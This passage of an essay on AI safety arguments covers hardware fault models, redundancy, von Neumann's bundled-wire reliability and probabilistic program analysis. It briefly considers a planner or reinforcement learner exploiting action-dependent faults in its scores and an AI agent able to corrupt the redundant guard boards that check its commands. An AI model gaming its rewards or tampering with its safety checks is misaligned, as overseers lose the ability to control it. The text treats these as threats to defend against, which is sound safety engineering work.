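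Less extreme claims can feasibly be tested. Testing the guard's rate of 11 FIT would take about three years on 10,000 devices, and a large operator could collect that much evidence during normal work.

The rule holds only if the test detects every failure. If it detects only a quarter of them, as when the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, the bound becomes 12/n, and demonstrating 1 FIT on 10,000 devices takes 137 years. The test inputs must also resemble those in actual use, so the rule gives no bound for a system that searches for unusual inputs.

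Testing more devices can't always make up for testing them for less time. Three million devices running for six weeks would supply the 3 × 10⁹ device-hours, but none of them would be old enough to show the kind of defect that appeared at ByteDance after a year. Running chips hot may speed up ageing, but then the result depends on an estimate of how much faster they aged.

Testing more devices does little to reveal a design mistake, because all the devices share it. If 10,000 chips run the same test program and none fails, the developer has tested 10,000 chips but tried only one set of inputs on the design. The number of different inputs tried matters more for finding design mistakes, and a single instruction that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs.

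Testing alone therefore cannot establish a rate of 1 FIT or less in a reasonable time, except for an operator with hundreds of thousands of devices and a very good detector. Someone who claims such a rate must be relying partly on something else, such as a physical model of the chip or an assumption that two machines fail independently. An assessor can use the 3/n rule to work out how much of the claim the test data support, and the rest depends on whether that model or assumption is right.

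## Replacing "never fails" with a probability bound

If a developer can't show by testing that a chip almost never fails, they can instead design the system so that a few wrong results do no harm. The safety argument then requires only that the number of faults stay within what the design tolerates, and an engineer can estimate the probability of that.

The replacement takes three steps:

1. Write a fault model, which states what can go wrong.
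2. Prove that the system is safe in every run with at most f faults of that kind.
3. Find an upper limit on the probability of more than f such faults, or of any fault of another kind.

Let a be the probability of harm when the faults stay within the tolerated limit, b the probability of more than f faults of the modelled kind, and c the probability of any other fault. Then

P(harm) ≤ a + b + c.

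This holds even if the faults are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The usual assumption of faithful execution is the special case f = 0, where the proof does not cover any run that has a fault.

### Writing the fault model

*Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (Perry, Mackey and colleagues, 2007) writes its fault model as rules of the machine, which avoids the ambiguity of the English descriptions engineers usually give of where and when a fault may strike. An ordinary rule gives the machine's next state after an instruction such as an addition. Three additional rules describe faults. One replaces the contents of any register with any other number, at any moment. The other two change an address or a value in the queue of pending memory writes. A run may include at most one fault, an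 assumption engineers call the single-event upset model.

The model leaves out faults in main memory and in the program's instructions, because Perry and colleagues assume that both are fully protected, as error-correcting codes often allow. ByteDance's engineers found one case in 35 million GPU-hours in which such codes missed a changed bit. On that hardware, c would have to include this kind of fault, at very roughly 29 FIT. A defect like the one in core 59 is also outside the model, because it can corrupt a result every time the program uses the defective circuit, which counts as many faults.

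*Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (Boston, Gong and Carbin, 2018) presents Leto, a verification tool that accepts a fault model written as code. For example, the model can define a reliable multiplication that returns the correct product and an unreliable one that may return any number. Using the unreliable version sets a flag that makes it unavailable for the rest of the run. Leto then tries to prove that the desired property holds no matter where in the run the unreliable version is used.

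A developer can also require that a wrong product be within some distance of the right one. This is useful for the Jacobi method, which solves a system of equations by repeatedly improving an approximation. An error sets the method back, but the number of extra rounds grows only with the logarithm of the error's size, so a limit on the error also limits the delay. The limit has to hold on the real chip, though, and a single flipped exponent bit could cause an error far larger than it allows.

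### Proving safety in spite of a fault

Perry and colleagues' design computes everything twice, using separate sets of instructions called green and blue. A result reaches the outside world only when the program writes it to memory. The green instructions put an address and a value in a queue, the blue instructions supply their own copies, and the hardware writes the value only if the copies match. If they differ, the machine reports a fault. The hardware must compare and write in a single operation, because otherwise a fault could occur between the two steps.

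Perry and colleagues proved that if a single fault occurs, at any time, the machine either writes the same sequence of values it would have written without the fault, or writes the beginning of that sequence and then reports a fault. This proves the fail-stop assumption, but only for faults that fit the model. They also proved that the machine never reports a fault when none has occurred.

A compiler can easily destroy this protection. To store the number 5 at address 256, the green instructions load 5 and 256 into two registers, and the blue instructions load them again into two others. An ordinary compiler might remove the duplication to save time. Both sets of instructions would then read the same registers, and if a fault changed the 5 to a 7, both sides of the comparison would be 7. To prevent this, Perry and colleagues use a type checker, a program that examines the finished machine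 code and rejects such cases. *Reasoning about Software in the Presence of Transient Faults*, a dissertation that extends the approach to three type systems, also requires only a check at the end of compilation, so the trusted base includes the type checker but not the compiler.

In tests, the protected programs took 34% longer than unprotected ones, much less than the doubling one might expect. This is an estimate, because the tests ran on ordinary processors with extra instructions to imitate the special hardware's timing.

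Stopping isn't always safe, so some systems have to continue after a fault. Elsman (2007) describes an earlier design by Walker and colleagues that performs every basic operation three times. It takes a majority vote before any operation that could change which instruction comes next, so it still gives the right result after one transient fault.

In these designs, at most one fault occurs. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked what can be done if every component may fail, including the ones that count the votes. His lectures appeared in print in 1956. He assumed that each component gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. If nothing corrects the errors, such a machine gradually loses its information. A memory cell that starts out right and renews its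 own contents once per cycle is still right after s cycles with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

If ε is one in a million, this falls to 57% after a million cycles, which is little better than a coin toss. Gács (1986) makes the general point that information stored anywhere in such a computation decays, so something has to actively maintain it.

Von Neumann first considered building each part of the machine three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the voting component fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

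ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Here 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If η is 1% and ε is 0.1%, voting reduces the error to about 0.13%. Further voting cannot reduce the error below ε, because the last voting component can itself fail. Each extra step in the machine's longest chain of operations also roughly triples the number of components. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps would need more components than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

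He avoided both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do, and anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, further components push the bundle back towards all or nothing. He gave these figures for components that fail once in 200 operations:

| Wires in each bundle | Probability that one operation malfunctions |
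|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The editor of a modern edition recalculated these values and got results up to about three times as high, which hardly affects the conclusion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of the time.

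Von Neumann's result shows that unreliable parts can make an extremely reliable machine if they fail independently. But he thought it much more realistic to let faults depend on each other and on the state of the machine. He used the simpler assumption of independence anyway. He also warned that in a machine with feedback, an error can return to the component that produced it and persist.

### Counting the faults

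Suppose a design tolerates one fault per interval, and at the end of each interval the machine restores everything from a clean copy. Let λ be the expected number of faults per interval, and suppose it is 10⁻³. If faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of two or more in one interval is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ λ²/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Tolerating a single fault has made an unsafe interval 2,000 times less likely. More generally, the probability of more than f faults is at most λ^(f+1) / (f + 1)!, which gives:

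| Faults tolerated per interval | Probability of more, if λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 24 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ |

These probabilities are for one interval. If each interval lasts a day and the design tolerates one fault, the probability adds up to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ over a year. Restoring the machine every hour instead would reduce this to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ without making the chip more reliable, because a second fault would have less time to occur before the first is cleared.

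In an online exchange about whether statistical methods could replace proofs for self-modifying agents, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept any method that gave a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per self-modification, provided its assumptions were true. Testing can't establish so low a probability for a general optimisation problem, because it would take about 10¹⁰⁰ trials under conditions that matched real use almost perfectly. Yudkowsky thought the bound might be derived from the low failure probabilities of transistors, together with a proof that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong.

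At the table's rate of 10⁻³ expected faults per modification, the program would have to survive any 24 wrong instructions. If it could survive only one, the expected number of faults per modification would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁰. For comparison, a chip with a rate of 1 FIT has about 3 × 10⁻¹³ expected faults per second.

Von Neumann's formula, if it holds at such small probabilities, would give a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with bundles of about 120,000 wires, even though each component fails once in 200 operations. In theory, then, independent faults do not prevent a machine from reaching the target. But nobody could show that a power surge, a design mistake or a flaw in the proof has a probability anywhere near that low.

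The target is also stricter than most purposes require. If an agent modifies itself a billion times, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per modification keeps the total risk below one in a million. At the rate in the table, tolerating four independent faults would be more than enough to achieve this.

### Calculating a program's reliability

Some programs have no redundancy, and their developers want to know how likely a run is to finish without error. Program logics can derive this from the failure probability of each operation. Das and Dey (2024) give a simple example in *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs*. To execute x = x + 3, the machine reads x, adds 3 and writes the result. If each operation succeeds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, all three succeed with probability 0.999³, or about 0.997.

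In Das and Dey's model, a failed operation returns a random number, which might be the right one, so they add a tiny amount to account for that chance. Real defects can be much less random, like the one at ByteDance that kept giving the same few wrong answers.

Rely (Carbin et al., 2013) also assumes independent failures. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi, 2018) avoids the assumption by adding failure probabilities instead of multiplying success probabilities. Its method labels each point in a run with a statement about the program's variables and an upper limit on the probability that the statement is false. By the union bound, these limits add up from one step to the next. Where a program takes only one of two branches, the method can use the larger limit instead of the sum.

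They tested this on an example from Rely, part of a video encoder that compares a block of pixels with several candidate blocks to find the closest match. Each unreliable operation fails with a probability of 10⁻⁷. The tool proved that the probability of any failure is at most

1.4 × 10⁻⁶ × (number of blocks) × height × width.

Each pixel requires 14 unreliable operations. For 20 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the bound on the probability of failure is about 0.007, which meets the goal of 0.01. With 25 blocks it rises to about 0.009, which still meets the goal, but 20 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels give about 0.029. Before running anything, a developer can use the formula to see how large a job the hardware can handle.

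For the first of these cases, the method guarantees a reliability of 0.992832, while Rely computes 0.994885. Smith and colleagues call their figure more conservative because they don't assume independence. But this can explain very little of the difference, because the reliability would be only 0.992858 if the same operations failed independently. The two analyses presumably count the operations differently or assign them different failure rates. Avoiding the independence assumption lowers the guaranteed reliability only slightly here, and it makes the guarantee valid even if failures are correlated.

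The bound is much less useful for larger computations. A language model with 7 billion weights performs at least 7 billion multiplications per token, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per multiplication would give a bound of at least 700, far above 1. Keeping the bound to one in a million per token would require a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ per multiplication. The bound also includes failures that would not have stopped the encoder from finding the best block.

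Adding up every step is wasteful when later steps can make up for earlier ones. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses a different method, illustrated with a race to position 100. The tortoise starts at 40 and moves one unit per round, while the hare starts at 0 and has an even chance of moving two units or staying put. The paper's tool searches for a function of the two positions that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the hare has won, and is never less than its average value one round later. The value of any such function is an upper limit on the hare's chance of winning from those positions. The tool found one that limits the chance from the starting positions to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

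Wang and colleagues also compute lower limits, which they apply to calculations on unreliable hardware. Someone checking a safety argument can use a lower limit to show that a developer's claimed failure probability is too low. But the method assumes that random choices are independent from round to round, and anyone applying it to a chip has to justify that assumption.

### Faults with a common cause

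The union bound can't show that two copies are better than one, because without further assumptions the copies might always fail together. Von Neumann's analysis has the same limitation. If the three inputs to a vote may fail together, his bound on the error is ε + 3η, which is worse than the η of a single copy. Redundancy therefore improves the bound only to the extent that someone can justify assuming the copies fail independently.

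Suppose three copies of a calculation each go wrong with probability p = 10⁻⁶, and a perfect voter takes the majority. If the copies fail independently, the result is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

Suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three copies in the same way. Such a cause occurs with probability 10⁻⁸, and the voter then accepts the wrong answer. The total probability of accepting a wrong answer is about 10⁻⁸, over 3,000 times higher than if all failures were independent. It would still be about 10⁻⁸ with fifty copies. Common causes would matter less than independent failures only if they accounted for fewer than about three in a million failures.

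Separate power supplies and buildings remove some common causes of failure, but not a design mistake that every copy shares. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, redundancy works well for hardware that wears out because such failures are generally independent. The same conclusion does not automatically apply to design faults. One remedy is to use different designs, such as processors from two manufacturers, but these can also fail together.

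The best-known evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently by running 27 separately written versions through a million tests each. According to Jack Ganssle's engineering blog, many of them failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but limited this conclusion to the particular problem in their experiment. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

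Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs may be hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version gets a random 1% of the hard ones wrong and no others. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. Two versions would fail together on one input in 100 million if their failures were independent, but here they do so on one in a million. A second version is still well worth having because it reduces undetected errors by a factor of 100, but multiplying the two failure rates would overstate the benefit a hundredfold. Chip designers probably find some of the same cases difficult too, so I expect a similar effect in processors.

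Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need. By the 3/n rule, showing that two versions rarely fail together takes as long as showing that the complete system rarely fails.

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. If one model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than programs written by 27 different people, because the same training shapes every version.

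### Faults that a system can cause or select

Some faults, such as row-hammer flips, depend on what the program does, so a value of λ measured on other programs may be far too low. Three copies of the same program may also make the same memory accesses and have similar flips.

Boston and colleagues include a row-hammer model that doesn't use probabilities. Unless the program has row-hammer protection switched on, any write to an unprotected region of memory may go wrong, and the proof has to hold no matter how many do. This is sensible when nobody knows the fault rate. In their example, however, a faulty write always increases a number by more than a set amount. The proof doesn't cover real flips, which could change the number by less or lower it by turning a 1 into a 0.

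An attacker may be able to choose where and when a fault occurs. Perry and colleagues' theorem still holds if the attacker can cause only one fault of the modelled kind, because it covers every possible place and time. But the estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for two faults in the same interval no longer applies, since an attacker who can cause one fault can often cause another. The bound on the number of faults then has to come from evidence about what the attacker can access.

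A search can have a similar effect by accident. Suppose a planner evaluates a million plans, and each evaluation has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of suffering more faults than the design tolerates. The expected number of evaluations that exceed the tolerance is 0.5. If the faults give a bad plan the highest score, the planner will choose it. The bound should therefore cover the whole search, not just each evaluation. A proof checker's average error rate is misleading about the proofs it accepts for the same reason.

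An input-dependent defect is worse because a planner that learns from its scores may start choosing inputs that trigger it. A reinforcement learner similarly exploits faults in its rewards when those faults depend on its actions.

### Whether reliable components make a safe system

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to using hardware-reliability methods to assess AI. Those methods rely on measured rates of random component failure, but software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design or something similar. She also argues that a system can do harm while meeting its specification, and that studying components one at a time misses failures caused by their interactions.

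Khlaaf is right that component reliability doesn't establish system safety. A fault bound limits b and c but doesn't change a, the probability of harm when the hardware stays within tolerance. If a language model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand, running it on three synchronised computers won't help, because all three will give the same advice. But her contrast between random hardware failures and systematic software failures is too sharp, since a defect like the one in core 59, or a design mistake in a chip, is as systematic as a software bug.

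A further objection is that the fault model is itself an assumption about hardware, so the argument has gained nothing. Boston and colleagues acknowledge that results about self-correcting algorithms depend on the fault model matching the actual machine. The objection is correct that the regress never ends, because no proof within a fault model can determine c, the probability of faults outside it. The problem of assumption coverage therefore remains.

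But the assumption that remains can be weaker than the one it replaces. On the same machine, "at most one fault per interval" is true whenever "no faults" is true, and sometimes when it isn't. Redundancy complicates the comparison because the extra copies and the voter can fail too, so the calculation has to include them.

The weaker assumption can also be easier to test. A machine that compares copies can log every disagreement, whereas silent corruption on an ordinary machine leaves no record. Suppose a fleet records single faults in about 10,000 of 10 million intervals, so λ is about 10⁻³. If faults are independent, about five intervals should have two or more. If the operators find 500, the faults aren't independent and the bound is wrong. Finding five would be weaker evidence for independence, because a common cause that gave every copy the same wrong answer would produce no disagreement.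 Operators can look for such errors by recomputing a sample of results on a different type of chip.

### When a fault bound can replace faithful execution

A fault bound can take the place of faithful execution in a safety argument if it meets these conditions:

- The fault model is precise enough for an engineer to tell whether a fault found in the field fits it.
- The proof covers every run with up to f such faults, including faults in the voter, the checker or the circuit that restores clean copies.
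- The fault rate comes from similar hardware of a similar age doing similar work, with an allowance for faults that the detectors miss.
- Common causes have their own term in the sum, unless the calculation never relies on independence.
- Neither the system nor an attacker can raise the number of faults, or else the proof tolerates everything they could cause.
- The bound covers the whole period and every candidate that the system considers, and the total is small compared with the risk that the argument claims to rule out.

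The warehouse guard could meet them with extra hardware. Suppose three guards on separate boards check each command, and the arm moves only if at least two approve. Operators restore all the boards every hour and replace any that disagrees with the others. As before, each board has a 10⁻⁴ chance per year of executing its program unfaithfully. If the boards fail independently, the yearly chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹². If 1% of the faults affect every board in the same way, that chance rises to about 10⁻⁶.

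The safety argument could then use 10⁻⁶ per year instead of assuming that a guard never fails. It would need evidence for the 1%, and would have to add the chance that the voter in the arm fails. The AI agent that proposes the commands must also be unable to cause faults in the boards, for instance through a shared memory chip.
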